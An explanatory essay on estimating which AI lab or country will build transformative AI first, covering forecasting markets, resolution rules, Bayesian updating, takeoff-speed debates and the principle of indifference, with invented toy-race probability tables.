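# Forecasting who will build transformative AI first: probabilities across labs and countries, and how to revise them

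## The question and who is in the running

Several companies, mostly American and some Chinese, are trying to build artificial intelligence that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Forecasting who will get there first means estimating a probability for each company, then using those to estimate one for each country. In June 2026, *Who will develop the first artificial general intelligence?* (2025), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, showed Alphabet, the owner of Google, at about 33%, Anthropic at 26% and OpenAI at 22%, with 78 people forecasting.

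Forecasters have done far more work on when transformative AI will arrive than on who will build it first. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, covers the surveys, markets and models used to forecast its arrival, but leaves the comparison of countries outside its scope.

### Transformative AI and AGI

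Transformative AI is AI that changes society on a scale comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Sarma and colleagues trace the definition to Holden Karnofsky, writing in 2016 for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Ajeya Cotra used it in an influential 2020 model of when there would be enough computing power to build such a system. The definition covers only the AI's effects, not how it works. Forecasters who need a number often take it to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth or the automation of a large part of cognitive labour.

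Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) set a different threshold in *Forecasting Transformative AI*. They required that AI replace humans in at least half of economically useful work, and noted that the field had no agreed threshold. When they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018, they left the term "transformative AI" out of the questionnaire and asked when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do.

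Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, as AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. OpenAI defines it somewhat more loosely, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". AGI and transformative AI overlap but are not the same. Gruetzemacher and colleagues count AGI as one form of transformative AI, but allow that a collection of narrow systems could transform society too. An AGI could also exist inside one company for months before anything outside changed.

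That gap is the main reason forecasters so often ask about AGI when they care about transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between a capability first existing (probably inside the company that developed it), its wide use, and its measurable effects on society. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. AI may well spread much faster, but a question about who transformed society first could still stay open for years, and by then several companies' systems would have contributed to the change. A forecasting site needs a written rule for deciding which answer is correct, called a resolution rule, and this is easier to write for a system that passes stated tests.

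Narrow, checkable targets are easier to reach than broad ones, so using them instead probably makes forecast dates earlier, as Sarma and colleagues point out. A target that is reached sooner should also favour whoever leads today, since rivals have less time to catch up.

AGI is not a settled term either. When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". Days earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term", according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra got close to the maximum score on ARC Prize's reasoning test. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reported that ARC Prize said the score was not proof of AGI, because the test's closed, rule-bound environments differ from the real world. If Brockman is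 right, the race to AGI is already over, and there is a separate dispute over which event should count as "first".

### The competitors in December 2026

Only a few companies build the most powerful AI systems. Three American labs released new flagship models within ten days of each other in November 2026, according to the release dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Its newest are GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both from 17 November.

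Anthropic makes the Claude models. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable but has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic sells it only to organisations it has vetted.

Google DeepMind is Google's AI lab and makes the Gemini models. Three versions of Gemini 4 (Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon) came out between 10 and 18 November. Forecasting questions often list the lab under its parent company, Alphabet.

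Two more American companies belong on most lists. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of his rocket firm SpaceX, makes Grok. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, makes the Muse family of models.

Among the Chinese labs, DeepSeek is best known for its open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Moonshot makes Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen, and launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November without releasing the weights. All three earn far less from AI than the American leaders. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms at about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. Z.ai and Tencent also have competitive models, and a forecaster has to decide whether to list them separately or group them under "other".

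Which lab is ahead depends on the measure, at least near the top. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one index. In late October, Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57, Google's 50, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 46 and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash 32. Releases in November raised the top scores. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), dated 17 November, ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first, GPT-6.2 Astra second and Gemini 4 Carbon third at 60. But the newsletter writer thezvi noted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable leads only at its most expensive setting, and that the leaders tie at 62 one setting lower.

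The choice of tests also matters. The best open-weight model trailed the leader by 3 points in the previous version of the index and by 12 in the October version, so a good part of the apparent gap between American and Chinese labs comes from which tests the index includes. No model led all nine tests in October. Kimi K3.1 Pro came first in one of the coding tests, and a Meta model came first in a test of work with documents.

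Arena, a site where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, ranks the labs quite differently. In the week of 16 to 22 November, Google held the first three places, Meta the fourth and Anthropic the fifth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. Neither OpenAI nor xAI had a model in the top ten. Moonshot's best model was 22nd and Alibaba's 26th, but the scores were close, with 1527 for the leader and 1488 for Moonshot. On the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader's answer to Moonshot's about 56% of the time.

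Both rankings cover only released models, and both change quickly. Sarma and colleagues note that four labs (xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI) released major models within 25 days in late 2025, and each briefly took top places before the next overtook it. A public ranking is therefore fairly weak evidence about who will be first.

### Probabilities and a toy race

To turn such evidence into numbers, take an invented race. Labs A, B and C are American and lab D is Chinese. A fifth entry, "Other", holds the probability that somebody outside the list wins. Suppose a forecaster starts with these figures, which are illustrations and describe no real company:

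| Winner | Probability |
|---|---|
| A | 30% |
| B | 25% |
| C | 20% |
| D | 15% |
| Other | 10% |

The forecast gives each possible winner a probability, assuming that somebody builds transformative AI and that exactly one contender gets there first. The list covers every possible winner, so the probabilities must add up to 100%, and raising one means lowering at least one other. The chance that one of several contenders wins is the sum of their probabilities, which is 75% for A, B and C.

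A conditional probability, written P(X | Y), is the probability of X given that Y is true. Say the forecaster thinks D needs time to catch up, so she gives D a 10% chance if transformative AI arrives by 2030 and a 20% chance if it arrives later. If she thinks early and late arrival are equally likely, her overall probability for D is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%, as in the table. Another forecaster can agree with both conditional probabilities and still reach a different overall figure because he disagrees about how likely early arrival is.

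The prior is the set of probabilities held before a given piece of evidence comes in. Bayes' rule gives the way to revise it. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Here P(H) is the prior, P(E | H) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence, whether H is true or false.

Suppose A opens the largest data centre of the year. The forecaster judges that A had a 60% chance of doing this if it is on course to win, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Since A's probability of winning was 30% before the news, the overall probability of the news was 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.39, and A's new probability is 0.18 / 0.39, or about 46%. If the news was equally likely whichever of the other four is on course to win, their probabilities shrink in proportion, to about 19% for B, 15% for C, 12% for D and 8% for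 Other.

A's probability rose from 30% to 46% because of the ratio of 60% to 30%. This is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. If the forecaster had given A a 60% chance of building the data centre in either case, the ratio would have been 1 and the news, however impressive, would not have changed any of the probabilities.

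### Who uses the estimates

People choosing where to work are one group who can use these probabilities. Imagine a safety researcher who believes that her work will matter only if she does it at the lab that wins. If she would be equally useful at A and at C, A is the better choice, because its probability of winning in the first table is 30% and C's is 20%. If she would be twice as useful at C, perhaps because few people there work on her problem, C is the better choice, since 2 × 20 is more than 30. A funder deciding which researchers to support can do the same calculation. The probability is one of several factors, and often not the deciding one.

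The problem is harder for governments because their decisions change the odds. A government that restricts exports of AI chips is assuming that chips help to decide who leads, and that its rival is close enough for this to matter. A figure for D alone is little help to that government. Sarma and colleagues make the general point that an official can't tell from a forecast of 20% whether a given policy would change that probability. The official needs two conditional probabilities, one with the policy and one without. Beliefs about who is ahead already influence policymakers in Washington. In September 2026 President Donald Trump rejected calls to slow AI development, arguing that China could then get ahead, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026).

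OpenAI, one of the competitors, has made a promise that depends on such a forecast. In its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, it promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. The Charter says a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

To apply this, OpenAI would have to judge who is ahead as well as how close AGI is. The quoted trigger covers only how close it is. In a close race, several rivals could each have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, even though only one can be first. They could then all meet the trigger at once, and it gives no guidance on which to assist.

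The promise has probably lapsed, although the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026. On 26 April, Altman (2026) set out five new principles in *Our principles* without repeating the promise. He wrote only that he expects periods of collaboration with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts". Euronews (2026) reported the next day that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safety-minded rival, and in June OpenAI (2026) said the five principles guide its work. Reporters were still testing the company's claims against the Charter's definition of AGI in September.

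OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft no longer depend on that definition either. An earlier agreement would have ended them once OpenAI reached AGI, but on 27 April the two companies made them independent of technical progress, as Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* recounts. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November, Altman and Brockman praise competition between AI companies as protection against concentrated power, a view that is hard to reconcile with standing aside for a rival.

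## What counts as being first

The probability that a given lab will be first means little without a rule for recognising the winner. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* noted in October 2026 that none of the four companies has defined what winning the AI race would mean. A lab can top a public benchmark and still have fewer paying customers than a rival with a cheaper, weaker model.

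A complete rule for who is first specifies what threshold a system has to cross, which developer gets the credit, which moment counts, and which country that developer belongs to. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about the race can still give quite different probabilities if they define one of these differently.

### The four parts of the definition

Thresholds for AGI vary a great deal. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will any national government publicly declare that Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has been achieved* (2025) cites a scale from Google DeepMind researchers on which the lowest level of AGI only has to match or slightly beat an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. Manifold's *Who Will Be the First to Reveal Human-Level AGI?*, a question on a site where people bet play money, requires the AI to perform as well as human professionals in at least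 95% of the remote jobs that existed in 2024, although a widespread consensus among AI researchers would override that test. The choice of threshold can change the forecast date by years. In July 2026, the median forecasts on Metaculus were September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for the first general one.

To handle the delay between building transformative AI and seeing its effects, a forecaster can credit the first model capable of causing the change, even if later models cause most of it.

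The developer is the organisation that leads the research and training, whoever owns or funds it.

At least four moments could be used to decide who was first: the day training ends, the day the lab's own staff start using the model, the day of release, and the day its effects on the world become visible. Most questions use a public moment, since outsiders can check it. The standard wording on Metaculus is "devised, tested, and publicly announced". Manifold's *What will be true about the first AGI that becomes accessible* requires the system to be open to everyone in at least three countries.

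The first AGI may come online well before the public learns of it. In *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known*, the Metaculus user uganda asked how many hours historians will decide passed between the first AGI coming online and its public debut. The median answer from 60 forecasters was about 1,200 hours, or 50 days. The middle half of their combined forecast ran from nine days to a little over seven months, and they gave a 17% chance to a gap of more than 10,000 hours, or nearly fourteen months.

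If the concern is who will hold the power of such a system, it is better to define "first" by the day a lab privately has it, because the lab could use the model for its own research from then on. However, outsiders may be unable to determine who was first for years.

The first developer is the organisation that led the research and training of the first model capable of transforming society. A model's date is the day it showed that capability inside the lab. A workable rule for the developer's country is the one where its controlling company has its headquarters.

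### Testing it on hard cases

Suppose lab A has a qualifying model in January but keeps it for its own researchers, and lab B releases a weaker one in March. A is first under the definition above. Under Manifold's rule, B wins if its model also clears the threshold, because the winner must be the first to reveal human-level AGI through a demonstration, a paper or other verifiable evidence. If B's model falls short, nobody has won yet under that rule.

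When labs are only weeks apart, the order in which they reveal their systems is a poor guide to the order in which they built them. Forecasters expect a secrecy gap of about 50 days, and in late 2025 four labs released major models within 25 days.

Suppose D steals A's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and starts using the model before A does. A was still first, because A led the research. But if D trains the stolen model further and only the improved version crosses the threshold, the definition doesn't clearly settle who was first. A did most of the research, but D did the training that got the model across the threshold, so somebody has to judge which contribution was larger. The answer hardly matters to a government worried about D, because D has the system either way.

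Two Manifold questions have conflicting rules for acquisitions. The question about revealing AGI gives the credit to whoever leads the research. If Meta bought Anthropic and paid for everything, Anthropic would still win as long as it led the work. *Who will lead the AGI race end of 2025?* gives the credit to the acquirer. If two listed companies had merged, it would have split the credit between them by valuation, so companies worth $300 billion and $100 billion would have received 75% and 25%.

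After OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and Microsoft offered him a job, one trader thought OpenAI might end up as a Microsoft subsidiary. Another asked who would get the credit if Microsoft bought OpenAI, and was told Microsoft would. Today, a rule that credits the acquirer would credit SpaceX if xAI were first.

When partners share the research and neither clearly leads, Manifold's question resolves to whichever partner ranks higher in a fixed order. OpenAI and Microsoft come first as a single entry, followed by Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and other companies, with governments and universities at the bottom. A joint effort by Google and Stanford would therefore count as Google's. The order settles disputes, but it's arbitrary and favours the names at the top in every unclear case.

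The same rules cover a state project that borrows staff from companies. The government is the developer if officials lead the research, and the company is the developer if it does most of the work with public money. An unclear case counts as the company's, because companies rank higher in the order. The country is usually the same either way, so this choice affects forecasts about labs much more than forecasts about countries.

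Google DeepMind presents the opposite problem, because its developer is clear but its country is not. The lab has its head office in London, but its parent company is in California, so the headquarters rule makes it American. The RAND Forecasting Initiative used looser wording in its question on whether a government would declare, by 31 July 2026, that its country had achieved AGI. A declaration could cover any organisation "based in or affiliated with" the country, so the British and American governments could both have claimed the same model. The date that counted was that of the declaration, so a government that exaggerated its country's progress could have beaten one whose country had achieved more.

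If two labs cross the threshold within weeks of each other, it may be impossible to tell which was first, because the tests will not be precise enough to detect so short a gap. It is probably fairest to call it a tie and give each lab half the credit.

A numerical target doesn't remove these arguments. The creator of Manifold's *Which lab will be the first to reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?* relied on the official leaderboard of a well-known reasoning test, but in April 2026 traders still disagreed about whether to count a "scaffold", meaning software that an outsider wraps around an existing model. One outsider's fairly simple scaffold had brought Anthropic's Opus 4.6 to about 80% on the public version of the test. The creator feared that the answer would depend on who submitted a scaffold for verification first. Traders also proposed splitting ties between labs, and using a model's release date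 instead of the date of its score.

Finally, AI may never become transformative. Then nobody is first, and a forecast that assumed somebody would be is void, neither right nor wrong.

### How much the rule moves the number

The toy race, again with invented figures, shows how large these effects can get. Let the starting probabilities be each lab's chance of being the first to have a qualifying model. Suppose A is secretive, so that in 40% of the cases where A gets there first, a rival reveals a qualifying model before A does. That moves 12 percentage points from A to its rivals, say 6 to B, 4 to C and 2 to D.

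Suppose also that B has a 20% chance of buying C before the race ends, and that C's researchers would keep leading their own work with the same chance of being first. If the acquirer gets the credit, a fifth of C's probability moves to B.

| Winner | First to have it, research leader credited | First to have it, acquirer credited | First to reveal it, research leader credited | First to reveal it, acquirer credited |
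|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% | 18% | 18% |
| B | 25% | 29% | 31% | 35.8% |
| C | 20% | 16% | 24% | 19.2% |
| D | 15% | 15% | 17% | 17% |
| Other | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A is the favourite in the first two columns and B in the last two. B's figure rises from 25% to almost 36%, although nobody's research changes. The rule for assigning labs to countries can matter even more. If C's researchers worked in London and its owner was in California, the American share in the first column would be 75% by ownership and 55% by location.

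Some questions don't require any test of the system. Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a market offered through a crypto wallet, requires only an official announcement in which a company states outright that it has achieved AGI. Phrases such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count, and Brockman's welcome to "the AGI era" probably wouldn't be enough on its own. Such a rule favours labs that are quick to make claims.

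A market's title can also mislead. Manifold's *Will China or the US announce ‘AGI’ first?* resolves YES if either country announces AGI and NO if neither does by the end of 2030. Its price of 60% in May 2026 was therefore an estimate of the chance that at least one of them would announce AGI, not the chance that a particular country would do so first. Bettors use the word "rulescuck" for someone who predicts events correctly but loses because of the fine print, according to *Mantic Monday*.

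### Whether there will be a first developer at all

All of this assumes that one lab will get there before the others by enough to matter, and some people doubt it. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their blog debate from late 2008. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, thought that a single AI might improve itself from obscurity to overwhelming superiority within weeks. Robin Hanson, an economist, expected the whole field to advance together. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares Hanson's picture to the industrial revolution, in which many people improved many technologies over decades, with no single moment when industrialisation happened.

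Hanson's argument starts from a large community of developers who have real customers and compete for market share. That describes December 2026 well enough.

Hanson then supposes that they mostly follow common standards of architecture and share content. Architecture here means the few most important features of a system's design, and content means the many small, modular pieces that fill it. Yudkowsky objected that AIs of different designs couldn't trade what they had learned, because their concepts would in effect be in different languages. Each was partly right. The leading labs have converged on large language models, as Hanson would have expected, and they quickly match one another's advances. But each lab trains its own models and doesn't pool the contents of its best ones with other labs. In November, for example, Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max.

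Hanson also supposes that AIs improve mainly by accumulating content, at a pace that depends on how much they already have, and that architecture makes little difference. If so, the sector could grow very fast without any project getting far ahead. He allows that a series of deep insights into architecture could change this, but thinks it would take a great many. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and he thinks even that would be nowhere near enough for one project to take over the world.

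The evidence for this last step comes mostly from other fields. In *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, Hanson pointed to research showing that most of the value in innovation comes from many small advances, and he saw no sign that AI was different. He said a second leap straight after AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go from scratch and surpassed human knowledge of it, would change his mind. So would a finding that citations in machine learning are concentrated in fewer papers than in other sciences.

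A commenter answered with the example of the first nuclear bomb. Many small improvements each left the maximum yield at zero, but together they produced 22 kilotons. That's a fair reply to the idea that small steps must have small results. But it doesn't show that one team will stay far ahead for long, since the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion with fewer premises. He argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so somebody will build a slightly worse AI before the most powerful one. He added that this earlier AI would already transform the world, bringing almost as much growth and military power as its successor. On this view, the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year, and the most powerful AI arrives in a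 world that has already changed a great deal.

Yudkowsky disputed both steps in a published exchange with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He agreed that a slightly worse version always exists, but thought this often proves nothing. An hour before the first nuclear pile went critical, it was almost critical. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, and these did not fly 80% slower. He rejected the second step altogether, arguing that a system with 95% of the technology may have far less than 10% of the impact, as chimpanzees do compared with humans. So far the evidence favours Christiano on the second step, because systems that most people don't call AGI already speed up programming and mathematics. We don't yet know whether the last stretch will be equally smooth.

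Even if Christiano is right on both counts, gradual progress doesn't imply that no project will be meaningfully first. One lab could build the slightly worse AI and then the better one, with everybody else a year behind. *Comparison of AI takeoff scenarios* lists the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo as holding roughly this view, that AI development won't jump suddenly but a single project can get far ahead. Christiano rejects both the sudden jump and the large lead, so he and Kokotajlo disagree about how far ahead one project can get.

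However smooth progress is, somebody will pass any precise test first unless there is an exact tie. The objection can therefore show at most that being first might not matter.

We can test whether being first reflects a real difference between two competitors by moving the threshold a little and seeing whether the winner changes. Suppose A's systems can do 90% of remote jobs in January, 95% in June and 99% in December, and B's reach the same levels in February, in May and in the following January. A is first at 90% and 99%, but B is first at 95%. Forecasting who reaches 95% first would then be close to forecasting a coin toss. If B instead reached every level a year after A, being first would reflect a real difference between them.

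It also matters whether the winner can use its lead before the others catch up. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* compares two labs to identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the time gap stays at three seconds. If 90% of the leading lab's new ideas come from discoveries open to everybody, however, the time gap shrinks sharply. Being first is therefore a bigger advantage when labs keep their ideas to themselves.

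The objection is weaker for countries than for labs. Historians agree that Britain was the first country to industrialise, even though they can't name the first firm to do so.

### Three different probabilities

With the rule settled, "the chance that lab A is first" can still mean three things. One is the probability that A is first given that somebody builds transformative AI. Another is the probability that A builds it first and does so by a stated date T, which is

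P(A first by T) = P(A first | it arrives by T) × P(it arrives by T).

The last is the probability that A is ahead by some measure on a stated date, whether or not anyone has built transformative AI by then.

The toy race shows how far apart they can be. Lab D had a 10% chance of being first if transformative AI arrives by the end of 2030 and a 20% chance if it arrives later, with early and late arrival equally likely. Suppose Lab A's chances in the same two cases are 40% and 20%, and there is a 90% chance that transformative AI arrives at all. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2030 is then 45%. The figures for being ahead on that date are separate guesses.

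| | A | D | All contenders together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, given that it happens | 30% | 15% | 100% |
| First by the end of 2030 | 18% | 4.5% | 45% |
| Ahead at the end of 2030 | 45% | 5% | 100% |

The middle row adds up to only 45% because in the remaining cases nobody has won by the deadline. The same forecaster can give A an 18% chance "by 2030" in one headline and a 30% chance in another on the same day. A lab that leads now will often have its highest probability in the bottom row, since its rivals have had less time to overtake it.

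Existing forecasting questions fall into all three groups. The Metaculus question about who will develop the first AGI stays open until the end of 2075, so it is close to "first, given that it happens". Solflare's market has deadlines, but it covers companies in general rather than a particular one. The Manifold question about the end of 2025 was only about who was ahead, which its author judged from the models he could use.

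Manifold's question about who will first reveal human-level AGI resolves to whoever has made the most progress if nobody has achieved it by 2030. Suppose there is a 40% chance of AGI before the deadline, contender A has a 40% chance of being first if that happens, and A has a 50% chance of being judged furthest along if it doesn't. A's fair price is then 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 50% = 46%, and 30 of those 46 percentage points come from cases in which nobody has built AGI.

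## Equal probabilities as a starting point

Once a forecaster has settled what "first" means, she needs starting probabilities. The simplest choice is to give each of the n outcomes on her list the same probability, 1/n. In the toy race, that means 20% each for A, B, C, D and Other. The earlier table gave A 30% and Other 10%, so it already reflected some opinion about the labs.

Starting with equal probabilities follows the principle of indifference, under which outcomes are treated as equally likely if nothing you know favours one over another. In the early nineteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to define an event's probability as the number of cases in which the event happens divided by the number of possible cases, provided that we have no reason to expect any one case more than another. The economist John Maynard Keynes gave the principle its present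 name in 1921 and showed how easily it goes wrong.

### The case for equal shares

The argument assumes that exactly one outcome on the list will happen, as in the toy race, and that the forecaster knows of no relevant difference between the outcomes. If swapping the labels on her files for labs A and D would change her forecast, she knows of a relevant difference between them. Almost everybody who follows AI knows of such differences, for instance that some labs have far more computing power than others, so equal probabilities are a starting point that she should then revise.

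Finally, equal probabilities follow from the rule of assuming no difference where you know of none. A forecaster who gave one candidate 30% and another 10%, while admitting she knew nothing to separate them, couldn't defend the gap. If no gap is defensible, all n candidates have equal probabilities, and since these add up to 100%, each is 1/n.

This rule is the weak point, because not knowing of a difference isn't the same as knowing there is none. Norton's *Problems for Probability* starts with dice, where the physical set-up settles the probabilities because the cube is symmetrical and the throw is vigorous. Nobody has checked the labs for a similar symmetry. A newcomer who has never heard of the five contenders would give each a 20% chance, and so would an expert who has studied them for years and found them evenly matched. But one good news story should change the newcomer's figures and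 hardly affect the expert's.

A different argument comes from scoring, and it needs no view about what ignorance implies. A common way to grade a forecast is its logarithmic loss, −ln(p), where ln is the natural logarithm and p is the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. Giving 100% to the right outcome costs nothing, and the loss grows without limit as p approaches zero. Here are the losses for three invented forecasts of the toy race:

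| Forecast for A, B, C, D, Other | A wins | B wins | C wins | D wins | Other wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 20%, 20%, 20% | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |
| 30%, 25%, 20%, 15%, 10% | 1.20 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 1.90 | 2.30 |
| 80%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 0.22 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

A forecast that gives each of the five outcomes 20% has a log loss of ln 5, or about 1.61, whichever outcome occurs. Every other forecast has a larger worst-case loss, because it must give at least one outcome less than 20%, and its loss exceeds 1.61 if that outcome occurs.

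This argument covers only the worst case, and most forecasters care more about the average. If the true chances are those in the middle row, a forecaster who uses them has an average loss of 1.54, only slightly below the 1.61 she would get from equal shares. If the true chances are those in the bottom row, using them lowers her average loss to 0.78, about half the loss from equal shares. The scoring argument is therefore good advice only for a forecaster who has no idea which row is right.

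Another argument for equal probabilities is that the leading labs are alike in practice. They all train large language models by broadly similar methods. People move between them. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Musk helped found OpenAI before he started xAI. The labs also share suppliers. Anthropic runs some of its models on chips that Google designs, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures the most advanced chips for both Google and Nvidia. When methods and people spread this easily, an advantage may disappear in about three months, and in late 2025 the lead changed hands even faster.

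This is probably the best of the arguments, but it depends on evidence about particular companies. It supports roughly equal shares for A, B and C. It gives less support to an equal share for D, because American export rules limit which chips a Chinese lab can buy, and none to an equal share for Other, which isn't a lab.

### The answer depends on the list

The main objection to the principle is that its answer depends on how the forecaster divides the outcomes. For example, she could give equal probabilities to eight labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta from the United States, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba from China. Each lab then gets 12.5%, so China gets 37.5%. If she gives equal probabilities to the two countries instead, China gets 50%. If she adds the rest of the world as a third option, China gets 33%. Adding two more Chinese labs, Z.ai and Tencent, to the list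 of eight also raises China to 50%, although nothing about China has changed.

The division matters for single labs too. Suppose she starts with countries and then shares each country's probability equally among its labs on the list:

| Equal shares over | United States | China | Rest of the world | OpenAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight labs | 62.5% | 37.5% | – | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| Ten labs | 50% | 50% | – | 10% | 10% |
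| Two countries, then the eight labs | 50% | 50% | – | 10% | 16.7% |
| Three regions, then the eight labs | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 6.7% | 11.1% |

In the last two rows, DeepSeek has a much higher probability than OpenAI only because the list has fewer Chinese labs to share China's half or third of the probability, so the ranking isn't defensible as a forecast.

Keynes used countries to show that the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to alternatives when there is no reason to favor any of them, can lead to a contradiction. Under this principle, someone who knows nothing about the countries' populations should think a stranger is as likely to come from Great Britain as from France, and as likely to come from Ireland as from France. By the same reasoning, the stranger is as likely to come from the British Isles as from France. But if Great Britain and Ireland are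 each as likely as France, the British Isles should be twice as likely. Keynes proposed applying the principle only to alternatives that can't be split further into alternatives of the same kind.

Keynes's condition partly helps with this race. A country isn't a basic unit, because "China wins" splits into "DeepSeek wins", "Moonshot wins" and so on. A lab comes closer to being one, especially if the rule for "first" credits a developer. But the condition doesn't settle how many labs belong on the list, and it rules out treating Other as a unit, because Other is meant to cover multiple possible winners. Other's 20% in the toy race is a placeholder until there is a reason for a better figure.

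Quantities that vary continuously have no basic units to which we can assign equal probabilities. The nineteenth-century French mathematician Joseph Bertrand showed this with lines drawn at random across a circle, but the same problem arises with a lab's progress. Suppose we know only that a lab will need between one and two years to finish. If every length of time in that range is equally likely, the chance that it finishes within 16 months is one in three. We could also describe our ignorance in terms of speed, with the lab completing between half of the work and all of it per year. If every speed in that range is equally likely, the chance is one in two, because finishing in 16 months means completing three quarters of the work per year, which is the middle of the range. Time and speed describe the same facts, and indifference gives us no reason to use one rather than the other.

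Philosophers have tried to rescue the principle by arguing that only one way of describing the possibilities is correct. Shackel, in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, examines the main attempts, finds that they fail, and concludes that the paradox still refutes the principle in its general form. That seems right for forecasting. Equal shares are a convention applied to a particular list of possibilities, so a forecaster who uses them should write down the list before she checks what it implies for China or her favourite lab.

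### The same effect in people's judgments

A forecaster who ignores the principle and relies on judgment still has this problem, because the way a question divides the outcomes also influences judgment. Two lines of psychological research are relevant here.

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed one explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). People, in their account, attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and two descriptions of the same event can receive different probabilities. Each description A has some support, s(A), which stands for how strong the evidence for it seems. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, give the formula for the judged probability of A against everything else:

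P(A) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(not A)).

"Not A" groups all the rivals together, and people give the group less support than the combined support they would give its members one at a time. Suppose five labs each have a support of 1. If a forecaster counts the four rivals in full, lab A gets 1/(1 + 4) = 20%. If she reduces the group's support by a quarter, from 4 to 3, A gets 1/(1 + 3) = 25%. She would do the same for each of the other labs, so her five probabilities would add up to 125%.

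Naming the members of a lump separately, which psychologists call unpacking, should therefore raise its total probability. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested this on 59 hospital doctors at Stanford, who read about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half got the same list plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. "None of the above" averaged 50% in the short list. In the long list, the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" together averaged 69%, although they covered the same illnesses. The average for gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%.

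In that case the longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they had forgotten. A second experiment makes forgetting an unlikely explanation. Redelmeier and colleagues described a man with a heart attack to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying later within a year, living one to ten years, or living more than ten years. Nobody could overlook the other possibilities, yet the four averages added to 164%. When medical students judged only survival or death in hospital, the two averages added to 99%, so the excess appeared only when the alternative combined several outcomes.

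Stronger evidence can make this worse. Brenner and Koehler describe an earlier experiment in which people judged how likely each of five murder suspects was to be guilty. The total exceeded 100% by more when the case notes implicated every suspect strongly than when they implicated each one slightly. Separate yes-or-no questions about each AI lab are open to the same error, since nothing makes the answers add up to 100%. After a month like November 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released flagship models, people could easily become more confident about each of the three labs' chances of being first.

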